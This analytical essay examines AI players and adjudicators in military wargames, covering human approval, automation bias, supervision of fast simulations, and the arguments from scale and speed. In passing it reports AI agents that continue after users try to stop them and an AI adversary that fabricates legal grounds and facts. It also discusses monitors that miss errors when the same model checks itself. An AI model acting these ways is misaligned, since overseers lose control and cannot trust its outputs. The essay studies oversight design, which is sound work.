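On 12 November 2025, two groups of sixteen officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College played out a campaign against a peer adversary in the Indo-Pacific. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by faculty and students of the college, describes each turn. Officers entered each unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet. An operator passed the rows to an AI agent that held the scenario, the relevant doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness. The agent returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words covering losses, new positions and fuel. The officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds together questioning and correcting the ruling before they began the next turn.

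The officers decided their own side's moves and approved the results. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated the density of missile salvos, corrected optimistic loss estimates, and stopped logistics units from moving without orders. The officers missed a fuel shortfall at a staging base on turn six, which the agent caught.

The exercise is best known for its speed. Its AI-assisted groups completed nine full turns in under three hours, while parallel groups without AI finished one or two. However, the article gives nine as the total for both AI-assisted groups, so each may have played only four or five. It suggests that hundreds of random draws within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Repeating the draws adds no new decisions by officers, so anyone studying human choice still has nine turns of evidence. The AI-assisted groups reportedly identified 40%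 more risks and branches than the groups without AI. They had also received two hours of special training, and the article mentions no random assignment, so AI may not account for the whole difference. The article's authors were reporting on their own exercise, and they recommend making the method standard at the college.

The Army War College divided the work differently in Pacific Strategy, a three-day teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. War Room, the college's online journal, published an account by Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield in September 2025. Student teams briefed their plans for half an hour and submitted five to ten pages. The faculty discussed the major results and gave both plans to a language model, which looked for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. In this first trial, the faculty deliberately gave the model no criteria. It generated three: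 risk against decisiveness, coordination across land, sea, air and other domains, and use of allies. These happened to resemble the curriculum, but anyone who approved the model's recommendation would also be approving criteria the model had chosen.

For large-scale combat, the order was reversed. The faculty determined the outcome, and the model then wrote the damage report. The model's role was mostly clerical, but one report left an amphibious brigade holding the seaport at Taichung with about 40% of its original strength, and the next Chinese move has to start from that figure. A teacher who checks only that the landing partly succeeded approves the figure without considering it.

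The faculty removed details the model had made up and sometimes changed outcomes to make students deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This may be reasonable in teaching, but it would bias a test of a plan. War Room calls the results "universally positive" but reports no measurements or comparison group, so the trial shows that the procedure is workable but not whether students learned more.

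### An AI Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run the same month by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Each turn, the national representatives submitted their own priorities, then had thirty minutes to find a majority for a joint response. If they failed, the alliance as a whole did nothing. The AI had to produce a single national decision each turn, working from a prompt that weighted Russian institutions and priorities and penalised escalation.

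The institute was studying the program, which reverses the usual argument. The institute needed people as credible opponents and judges, and was explicitly not evaluating how well they made decisions.

The AI played Russia capably. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic crude exports and staged media footage, and the attachés disagreed over whether to press on. Participants and four outside experts on Russia found much of this recognisably Russian, but too measured. The AI made no nuclear threats and used none of the personal back channels between leaders that the experts expected. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty on escalation and partly to the tendencies of language models, but the two effects can't be separated on the evidence of a single game. There was also no human Red team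 playing against the same attachés for comparison.

The weak point was the gamemaster's "light-touch review" of the AI's outputs, which checked only for obvious errors or factual impossibilities and did not rewrite the AI's decisions. On turn one, Russia offered Poland preferential terms on liquefied natural gas, although Russia exports none to Poland. The reviewer also missed that the AI had based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, which provides for no such zones. An opposing player, the Latvian attaché, pointed this out during play.

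The second error was hard to classify, which makes it harder to blame the gamemaster. Elsewhere, Wolfe counts a legal framework that the AI fabricated as a success because it forced the allies to argue about how to answer a baseless but plausible claim. A real government might also misuse a treaty on purpose. A reviewer would have to know why the AI made a claim to tell whether it was a mistake or a deliberate bluff, but the AI's short rationales mostly described what a move accomplished. Wolfe recommends requiring the AI to record which alternatives it rejected and why, and suggests fact-checking moves before they reach the players. It is not clear that moves in this game needed the gamemaster's approval. If they did not, Russia's decisions were on-the-loop rather than in-the-loop.

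### GenWar: from plain words to simulation inputs

A captain's order must be converted into numbers before a detailed simulation can use it. The US armed forces often use the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which models weapons and platforms. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, a human analyst ordinarily writes down how each platform should behave, codes that into AFSIM and examines the output, according to APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* reports that setting up a scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more.

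In the laboratory's GenWar tool, the user describes in plain English what should happen, a language model translates this into AFSIM inputs within minutes, and AFSIM works out the consequences. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* offers the tool even to novices. Because people can state their intent directly, the tool helps them make decisions rather than only approve them. The design could also leave people approving moves they didn't devise, since Johns Hopkins APL (2025) plans for AI players that propose and test their own. For tabletop exercises, Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) describes AI agents that act as staff advisers or enemy leaders.

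Language models can produce false information, and the laboratory relies on AFSIM to catch it. AFSIM rejects inputs that make no physical sense, so the chatbot "can't spin off into 'I landed 16 aircraft on the moon'", Andrew Mara of the laboratory told Breaking Defense.

Suppose Blue's captain types, "Put the frigate between the boats and the tanker, but don't provoke them." The simulation needs a position, a speed, a closest distance and settings for radar and weapons. If the language model sets the speed at ninety knots, the physics model should reject it. But a closest distance of three hundred metres is as physically possible as one of three thousand, and only one of them may be what the captain meant by not provoking anyone. The physics model can't tell which, because it has no measure of provocation. It also can't detect foolish tactics, or a Red commander who behaves like nobody in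 Red's navy. If the database gives a missile the wrong range, the simulation will apply the error consistently. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar raise a related worry about models that script the behaviour of thousands of enemy platforms, where the assumptions compound while the output looks scientific.

Translating the captain's order into simulation inputs thus involves a small, hidden decision. A game team could expose it by showing the captain the inputs in ordinary words before the run, such as that the frigate will pass three hundred metres ahead with its fire-control radar on. The captain would then be approving the translation, but would be well placed to judge it, because nobody knows better what the order meant.

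### What makes an approval a decision

Most approvers have no such advantage. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The warning about the fuel shortfall on turn six helped the officers at the staff college, but a team that gets used to such warnings may stop looking for shortages itself and miss one the system doesn't flag. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

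Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar think automation bias is common in adjudication. They say players can question a human umpire who rules that a carrier survived a missile salvo, but people often accept the same ruling from a model without question. They offer no measurements, but Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in a simpler task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what the survey called an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries.

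The cadets changed their answers at a little over half the public's rate. They switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for one still in testing), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. That may be right, but the cadets were also better at the task (77% correct in practice rounds, against 52% for the public), so they had less reason to switch. The public survey also dated from 2022. More important for wargames, everyone in the experiment had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice. An umpire who sees the program's ruling first has no earlier answer to defend, so the cadets' result is probably too optimistic for that situation.

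A game team can follow the same order as the experiment, with the umpire writing down a ruling on the collision before opening the program's. Any disagreement is then visible, and the umpire has to resolve it. This takes time, which approvers tend to lack. A ruling of 800 to 1,200 words takes roughly three to five minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the staff college's huddles lasted a minute and a half at most. Sixteen officers could divide the text among them, and they may have read some of it outside the huddle, but nobody could have weighed the whole ruling during the huddle.

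More time would not help an approver who lacks the right information, and some of that information does not appear in the ruling. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested AI adjudicators on 378 scripted player actions from nine games. Players stated their odds of success, the adjudicator set a target number, and the roll of a twenty-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had the same AI rule on the same actions again. Under free adjudication, 14 to 16% of outcomes changed between success and failure. Under semi-rigid adjudication, which started from a rulebook number, 3 to 6% changed. For one action with stated odds of 60% and a roll of 10, the rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

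An umpire asked to approve either ruling would have seen a defensible number. The umpire would have to run the ruling again to see that the AI might have decided the other way, and at these rates that would happen for about six of the 42 actions in each game. Totals can also hide reversals. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight. Epstein measured whether the rulings were stable, not whether they were right, and used a single scenario about an AI security incident, so the percentages may not apply to naval combat. But a game team can measure stability in advance and tell the umpire, much as the cadets in the survey were told how well tested their adviser was.

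The rulebook number also gives the umpire an alternative to the AI's proposal. Before a game, the Naval War College has experts agree on probabilities for common engagements. The staff college's officers used their missile tables for the same purpose when they corrected the agent. The umpire can compare the AI's ruling with the table and ask why they differ. Without a table, an umpire who rejects a proposal has to invent a replacement while forty people wait for the next turn, so accepting the proposal is much easier.

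An approver also needs the authority to use the alternative. The War College's faculty had that authority and changed outcomes freely. The Arctic gamemaster only checked Russia's moves for impossibilities and did not rewrite them, so he or she could at most keep them factually sound.

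## On-the-loop designs: a person supervises and can interrupt

In an on-the-loop design, orders take effect whether or not anyone has read them. The supervisor's influence depends on noticing a mistake, understanding it and stepping in. The Department of the Air Force's *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2026), an updated posting of its 2025 request to industry, assigns in-the-loop adjudication to observing "cognitive friction and improvisation" and on-the-loop adjudication to "scalable abstraction and broad exploration". Both must have full audit logs and a means of override. As of the posting, the service had no plan to invite bids.

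### What the supervisor sees and does

Suppose programs play both Red and Blue in the strait and another program adjudicates. The supervisor has a map, a clock, a running list of orders and perhaps the reasons the programs gave for them. Nobody can follow all of this for long, so the software has to alert the supervisor when something needs attention. The simplest alerts respond to conditions set before the run, such as any shot being fired or any frigate coming within 500 metres of a patrol boat. Software can also compare a run with earlier ones and flag it if it looks unusual. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of game-playing AI for military use, gives the example of Blue losing its only aircraft carrier early to a lucky missile. If that happens in 2 to 5% of games, the risk is an important finding, but an analyst can easily miss it in the data.

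A threshold catches only what its author foresaw, but a language model that reads the orders can flag less predictable things, including choices that nobody knew a program had made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring programs can find consequential choices that an AI agent never brought to its user's attention, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. For instance, Blue's program might assume that every tanker captain obeys the navy. That assumption would not trigger any threshold, but the thirty-day result could depend on it.

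*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with most of the controls a supervisor needs after an alert. It was built for teams of AI agents that browse the web and write code. The agents send one another messages through a queue, and the user can stop the queue or release messages one at a time. The tool saves every agent's state before each message, so the user can go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. The original conversation stays on record beside the new branch. In the strait, a supervisor could pause at Red's order to board the tanker, change it to an order to follow the tanker, and compare the two branches.

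The supervisor could also abandon the run or take over Red's seat. Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe software uses a web page to show human players the prompts that a language model would otherwise have received. A supervisor taking over Red could use the same kind of page.

Restoring a run exactly is hard. Epperson and colleagues settled for "good enough" checkpoints because nobody can save the full state of a live web page. The problem is milder in a wargame, but it still exists. If the checkpoint stores the ships' positions but not the threat that Red's program made on turn six, Red will behave as though it never made one. If the software also restores the random numbers, any difference between the branches comes from the changed order. If it draws new ones, the frigate may do better the second time by chance.

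A supervisor's correction can also fail. Epperson and colleagues gave eight people a failed run, a list of what had gone wrong and thirty minutes to edit the agents' messages. Only two got the agents to the right answer. The study used tasks that these agents consistently failed, and the agents are now old, so the success rate would probably be higher today. Still, a supervisor who knows what is wrong with Red's admiral may not be able to fix it by editing an order.

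### Mistakes that can be undone

Someone supervising a weapon has to interrupt before it fires. People who delegate everyday work to AI agents face a similar deadline. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, includes cases where agents return control only after consequential actions have begun or finished, and cases where they carry on after the user has tried to stop them. In a simulation, late intervention usually does little harm, provided that somebody notices the error before anyone uses the result. If Red fires on the tanker on turn nine and the supervisor notices on turn fourteen, the team restores turn eight and loses a few turns of computing.

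Rewinding the simulation does not undo some consequences. A sponsor who has already read the report may have moved the real escorts. If a reinforcement-learning program has trained on the faulty runs, the team has to retrain it as well as replay the runs. Human players also remember what they have seen, so an officer who plays Blue against an AI Red will still know after a rewind to turn eight that Red was about to fire.

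Rewinding can also bias the results. According to *AI and Wargaming*, computer-moderated wargames always let people adjust the state of play or return to an earlier point, which saves the human players' time. If a carrier sinks early, for example, the staff can start a new branch in which the missile missed, but they must log the loss. Suppose Blue fails in 40% of runs, and a supervisor suspects a fault each time, replays the failed run once and keeps only the replay. Blue then fails in 16% of the recorded runs (0.4 × 0.4), even though its forces and plan haven't changed. An analytical game therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, about which faults justify a rewind, and the team has to keep the abandoned branches.

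### The time budget

Live and virtual simulations, in which people operate the equipment, must run in real time so that a pilot can make decisions, while a constructive simulation has its own clock and can run slower or faster than real time (Loper and Sitterle, 2023, *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*). A team that supervises AI players in a constructive simulation can therefore choose how fast it runs.

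DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) reports that the service aims to run simulations at up to 10,000 times real time. At that speed, a simulated day lasts 8.64 seconds and the thirty-day strait campaign takes four minutes and 19 seconds. If a supervisor takes ten seconds to read an alert and press pause, almost 28 simulated hours pass. Reading a 600-word account of one turn at 250 words a minute takes 144 seconds, or nearly 17 simulated days.

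Games with people at the centre move far more slowly. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes the first game on the service's WarMatrix system, in March 2026. More than 150 participants took two weeks to play just over six moves of 24 simulated hours each. A simulation running at 10,000 times real time would cover six days in 52 seconds.

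Nobody can supervise individual decisions at that speed, but a person can supervise alerts if the software pauses the run whenever it raises one. The number of alerts then limits how many runs a person can supervise. At two alerts per run and three minutes per alert, a thousand runs take a hundred hours of the supervisor's time. A stricter threshold that produces one alert in every ten runs cuts this to five hours, but more faults go undetected.

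Another option is to use checkpoints, where every run stops for review at a fixed point, such as the end of day ten. In its request, the Department of the Air Force describes a similar simulation that pauses at "key inflection points" and shows a commander clusters of outcomes from millions of possible branches. The commander would have to rely on the clustering, because looking at a million branches for one second each would take more than eleven days nonstop. The remaining option is to read a sample of complete runs.

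### How many runs to read

Suppose Red's program confuses two ports in 1% of runs and sends its boats the wrong way. If a supervisor reads fifty runs picked at random, the chance that none of them has the fault is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so a supervisor who finds nothing has learned little. With 300 runs, the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.99^300, or about 5%. For other rates, the number of runs needed to reach 5% is roughly three divided by the rate, so a fault in one run per thousand would need about 3,000.

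These calculations assume there are far more runs than the supervisor reads. If there are 1,000 runs and ten are faulty, reading 300 misses all ten about 3% of the time. At 36 minutes per fifteen-turn run, reading 50 runs takes 30 hours, and reading 300 takes 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

These calculations also assume that the supervisor recognises the fault on sight. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough figure for how often people do. Each of its 36 participants completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome, or 39%. A wargame supervisor who recognised faults at that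 rate would have about a 31% chance of missing the 1% fault in 300 readings, and would need around 760 readings to bring that chance back to 5%.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats every reading as an independent chance to catch the error. A supervisor who doesn't know Red's ports will miss the same error each time. If 39% is the chance that a supervisor can recognise the fault at all, a supervisor who does 300 readings will miss it about 62% of the time, and further reading by the same person barely helps. A second reader with different knowledge would help more. The 39% is only an illustration, because it comes from programming rather than wargaming and the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A game team can measure its own rate by planting known faults in some of the runs.

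### Faults that look right

Comparing runs won't reveal a fault that they all share, even though the fault is present in any run the supervisor opens. If the database gives Red's missile half its true range, Blue's escorts survive in run after run, and the consistent results look like evidence that the outcome is correct.

AI players can share a habit of judgement in the same way. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares expert humans with language models in a wargame. In its samples of simulated discussion, each player speaks almost exactly once and there is little disagreement. With GPT-3.5, the players almost always chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" first, and with GPT-4 they mostly did the same. Holding fire is a sensible order, so any one transcript would satisfy a supervisor. The pattern would look odd only to someone who expects advisers to argue or can compare the transcripts with records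 of human games. Both models are long out of date, but this difficulty remains.

A plausible process can mislead people about a single run too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by citing the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. In the third study, a new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster. But their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the strait, Red's program might list its interests, compare options and choose a moderate one, all in good prose. The supervisor would do better to check whether Red owns a tug that could tow the tanker away than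 to rely on that reasoning.

Alerts offer less protection when the model that wrote the orders also writes the alerts. If the model that played Russia in Wolfe's Arctic game had also checked its own gas offer to Poland, it might well have repeated the mistake and raised no alarm. In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe the general danger as a decision loop that becomes "self-referential" and reinforces its own assumptions. The problem can also affect the review after a game. Harper reports that service members in the planned tournament against an AI adversary will have a review tool that includes a language model. If the same model drives the adversary, its account of the adversary's mistakes deserves some caution.

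AI agents do catch one another's errors, however. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces the errors in three experiments that a person ran with a team of agents. Between 40 and 55% of corrections involved more than one AI agent. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that the study calls "cogs". The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person could check whether the output made physical and scientific sense. A wargame team could divide the work similarly, with a program, preferably built on a different model from the players, checking orders against the database and an officer looking for actions that no navy would take.

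### Losing attention and the readiness to take over

Supervisors can also lose track of a task because a machine is doing it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and measured how long they took to make decisions after the system failed. Slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation, and the loss of understanding depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answers.

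Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with seventeen others that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and averaged the rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51, from sixteen experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.84. Situation awareness also declined with more automation (−0.29), but less consistently. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

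Most of the harm seemed to come when the machine went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six had measured it. On-the-loop designs always include this change, because the program chooses the action.

These results may not carry over to a large wargame. Most participants were students, though the few experiments with experts showed the same pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes earlier findings on driving as mixed, both on mental workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

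The experiment with the coding agent is closer to the supervision of AI players, and it suggests that people can actively check an AI's work and still miss defects. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants made at least one check beyond the required one. Many of these checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again, and could not have exposed the defect. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

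Participants paid closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, a supervisor who has just caught Red doing something absurd will read the next run carefully but may skim the one after that.

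Readiness to take over matters less in a simulation than in a cockpit, because the supervisor can pause. In an earlier part of the study by Epperson and colleagues, six people looked for errors in agent runs of 6,000 to 7,000 words. They spent about ten of their fifteen minutes reading before they tried an edit. A supervisor can pause a simulation for that long, while a pilot whose autopilot has just failed has to act sooner. The findings on attention transfer to simulation more fully than those on readiness, because a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong before rewinding a run.

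### Whether autonomy or weak engagement raises the risk

In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano claim that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They set out five levels of autonomy, from AI that assists to systems that direct themselves. On-the-loop designs resemble the third level, "supervisory autonomy", where Annett and Giordano expect people to drift into passive monitoring. To counter this, they propose structured points of intervention and enforced reviews. The essay concerns military operations and offers no data for its claim about risk, but some of the experiments are relevant to it.

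The coding experiment partly supports the claim. The agent had the same autonomy throughout, and results varied with how well people checked. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. They fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising what the checks revealed.

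*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) also favours keeping people engaged. When a computer located and identified a target but the pilot controlled weapon release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. However, the experiment changed autonomy and engagement together, so it can't show which one made the difference.

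Arithmetic counts against the other half of the claim. If a supervisor whose attention never flags catches 39% of faulty orders, 61 out of every 100 get through. If the programs then make ten times as many decisions at the same error rate, 610 get through, although the supervisor is just as engaged. Weak engagement doesn't always raise the risk, either. If the question is whether eight escorts carry enough missiles, and the team has validated the model against real firing data, a supervisor who dozes through a thousand runs has probably done no harm.

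Annett and Giordano could reply that they define involvement broadly, to include the ability to understand, challenge or override outputs at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". On that definition, a supervisor who can't keep up is not meaningfully involved, but a designer who is absent during the run may be. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, and a game team can no longer use it to decide whether anyone needs to watch the screen.

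Their practical proposals are more useful. They call for mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, with deeper involvement where the risk is higher. In the strait, the run could pause before the first use of force until the supervisor had written down Red's reason for firing and whether to allow it. A person would then be in the loop for that decision, and the rest of the run could continue at machine speed.

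A supervisor who finds a smaller fault must decide how much to trust the program afterwards. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) uses the example of a coding agent that looks for a file in the wrong place and later reports that a setup step is missing when it isn't. After the first slip, a person could take control, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it continue. In a study of how the AI plays, if Red's program has confused two ports once, closer checking is usually the better choice. It takes more reading time, but taking over Red's seat would replace the behaviour that the team wants to observe.

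## The arguments from scale and speed for reducing human involvement

A person who has to read alerts can supervise only a limited number of runs, and many people who build military simulations would rather remove the supervisor than reduce the number of runs, for two reasons. The argument from scale is that a few games with human players cannot show the range of things that might happen. The argument from speed is that people decide slowly and commanders may not be able to wait. Matt Caffrey, a former chief of wargaming at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes both arguments in *AI Key to Unlocking Full Potential of Defense Wargaming* (2023), which treats AI as the way to a new generation of wargames. The two arguments call for different changes to a game, and a sponsor can accept one without the other.

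### The argument from scale

With its steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A war, or one play of a wargame, is a single pass through many chance events, and what happens need not be the likeliest outcome.
2. Planners need to know the range of outcomes and roughly how likely each one is.
3. Games with human players take so long that a staff can hold only one or two.
4. Software can repeat a campaign thousands of times, but the results go wrong unless someone or something makes new decisions as events unfold.
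5. If people make those decisions, the software slows to their pace.
6. AI players can make them at the software's pace.
7. So planners who want the range have to let AI players replace people.

Most of these premises are Caffrey's, including the warning that computer-assisted games can come out "very, very wrong" once they run past a single decision cycle. In January 2026, Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force strategy official, joked about the third premise, saying that weeks of traditional play give the service a "'Monte Carlo' of one" (Heckmann, 2026, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*). A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model repeatedly with fresh random draws and counts the results.

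The first premise is hard to dispute, but whether the second holds depends on the question the game is meant to answer. If Red discovers in a single game that it can close the strait by sinking an old freighter in the channel, Blue's staff has a problem to fix, and it hardly matters whether Red would think of this in 5% of games or 50%. Frequencies matter more when the sponsor has to weigh one risk against another, such as a 20% chance of war with convoys against a guaranteed delay on the longer route.

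The third premise is true of very large games, but not of a one-day strait game with five players, which a staff could run twenty times in a month. Services that hold only one or two games have usually chosen to make each one big.

The conclusion also goes further than Caffrey's proposal that AI act as "subordinate decision makers". Officers could write Blue's plan and standing orders, and AI captains could then carry them out a thousand times. Nobody would revise the plan partway through a run, so the runs would test the plan as written, not how a commander would adapt it. That may be good enough for a staff comparing plans.

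### What more runs do to the error

Suppose that if people played the strait game many times, 20% of the games would end in war. The staff does not know this figure and has to estimate it from the games it runs. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true figure by chance. For a probability *p* and *n* independent runs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.2, the standard error is √(0.16/2) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points, for two runs, 9 points for twenty runs and 1.3 points for a thousand.

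Two games are even less useful than one would expect from the 28 points, because they can only produce an estimate of 0, 50 or 100%. There is also a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither game ends in war, in which case the staff may conclude that there is no danger. With twenty games, the chance of seeing no war falls to about 1%. The argument from scale is therefore correct that one or two games are too few to estimate a probability, but going from two games to twenty removes far more error than going from twenty to a thousand.

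The calculation assumes that the players choose as people would. If AI players chose war 30 percentage points more often, half their games would end in war. The table gives the errors in that case, in percentage points.

| Runs | Standard error if players choose as people would | Standard error with the AI players | Typical total error with the AI players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 35 | 46 |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 32 |
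| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 30 |

The total error combines luck and bias (as the square root of the sum of their squares), and more runs reduce only the luck. After a thousand runs, the staff would report a 50% risk of war, give or take three points, when the true figure is thirty points away. Two human games, with a typical error of 28 points, would be slightly more accurate than a thousand AI runs, or even a million. Their unreliability would also be obvious, whereas a sponsor would likely believe the narrow margin of error from the thousand runs.

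The 30-point gap is invented, and the real one would have to be measured by experiment. Schneider and McSpadden discuss a tendency of AI models to escalate, but League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, hold that its source is still unknown. The argument from scale is much stronger if the gap is smaller. If the AI players were ten points too warlike, a thousand AI runs would be about as accurate as 16 human games. At five points, they would be about as accurate as 60 human games, and few staffs could hold that many.

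Relying on this requires showing that the gap is small, which takes games with human players. Twenty such games would probably be enough to detect a gap of 30 points, which is more than three times their standard error, but could easily be too few to detect a gap of ten.

Planners often want to know which of two plans is better, and many runs with biased AI players can still help them decide, because a bias that affects both plans equally cancels out. Suppose convoys lead to war in 20% of human games and the longer route in 10%, while the rates with AI players are 50% and 40%. Both AI rates are wrong, but the ten-point difference is right, and a thousand runs of each plan would measure it with a standard error of about two points. With two human games of each plan, the standard error would be 35 points. The bias does not cancel out if it depends on the plan. If an AI Red treats every warship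 as a provocation but ignores a lone tanker far out at sea, convoys will look worse than they are.

The formula also treats the runs as independent. A thousand runs of one AI admiral vary the dice but not the commander's temperament, whereas a thousand games with different officers as Red's admiral would vary both. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per commander and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from who commands. If that share is a tenth, a thousand runs of one admiral are equivalent to only about ten games with ten different commanders. Dividing the same thousand runs among ten AI admirals would make them equivalent to about 92 games, each with a different commander. This is a decent argument for the commander "personas" that Eliahu Niewood suggested, according to Losey, provided that the personas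 differ from one another about as much as real commanders do.

Bias can come from the rules as well as the players. The first computer version of Chretien's logistics game measured supply lines as straight lines, so convoys drove through mountains, and every repetition would have contained the same impossible routes. Chretien looked for implausible behaviour, traced it to a rule, changed the rule and ran the campaigns again. He found these corrections more valuable than the final tables of wins and losses. Repetition helped because a designer who read the runs had more chances to notice implausible behaviour, so the benefit depends on someone continuing to read them.

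### The argument from speed

This argument is shorter:

1. People slow a run to roughly the pace of a manual game.
2. Commanders need some results sooner than a game at that pace can deliver them.
3. A rival who gets such results faster will have an advantage.
4. So people should make fewer of the decisions during a run.

Caffrey wants every decision cycle, the time between one decision and the next, to have a wargame that can finish within it. But people have not always been the cause of delay. In an interview with Defense News that Military Times carried, Caffrey recalled large computer models that could not adjudicate four moves in a week, so panels of experts ruled on the moves instead. The models were still running after the game ended. The same article describes "pucksters", people who sit at terminals and steer enemy forces because computer opponents had trouble with tasks as simple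 as marching tanks down a road. Better software could do the pucksters' work without replacing any commanders.

Deadlines for simulation results vary widely. Blue's fleet commander may have to choose between convoys and the longer route by Friday, while a service choosing its forces for 2036 has months at least. In both cases, a faster simulation can leave more time for human involvement. If the runs take one night instead of four days, the staff gains three days to read the results. The argument from speed applies only when people's decisions or reading, rather than the computing, would make the result late.

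### What the Air Force asked for

WarMatrix, the US Air Force's new wargaming system, is an attempt to gain both scale and speed. In a request for information to industry on 23 November 2025 (*RFI*, 2025), the Department of the Air Force said it "ideally" wanted to accelerate simulations "up to 10,000x real-time". Military Times and DefenseScoop correctly reported this figure as a speed, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* took it to mean as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision or input.

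The magazine was right about the ambition, since the same document mentions weighing cost against risk across "thousands of scenarios". But the number of runs a service can complete doesn't depend only on the speed of each run. At 10,000 times real time, playing the thirty-day strait campaign 10,000 times takes thirty days on one computer and about seven hours on a hundred. A service that mainly wants more runs can therefore buy more computers, without making any run too fast for a person to follow.

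The Department of the Air Force requested two adjudication modes, in-the-loop and on-the-loop, and both let a person override a ruling. But the request also allows games without human players, in which AI agents choose the moves for both sides. At the target speed, the umpire's power to override rulings in such a game would be nominal.

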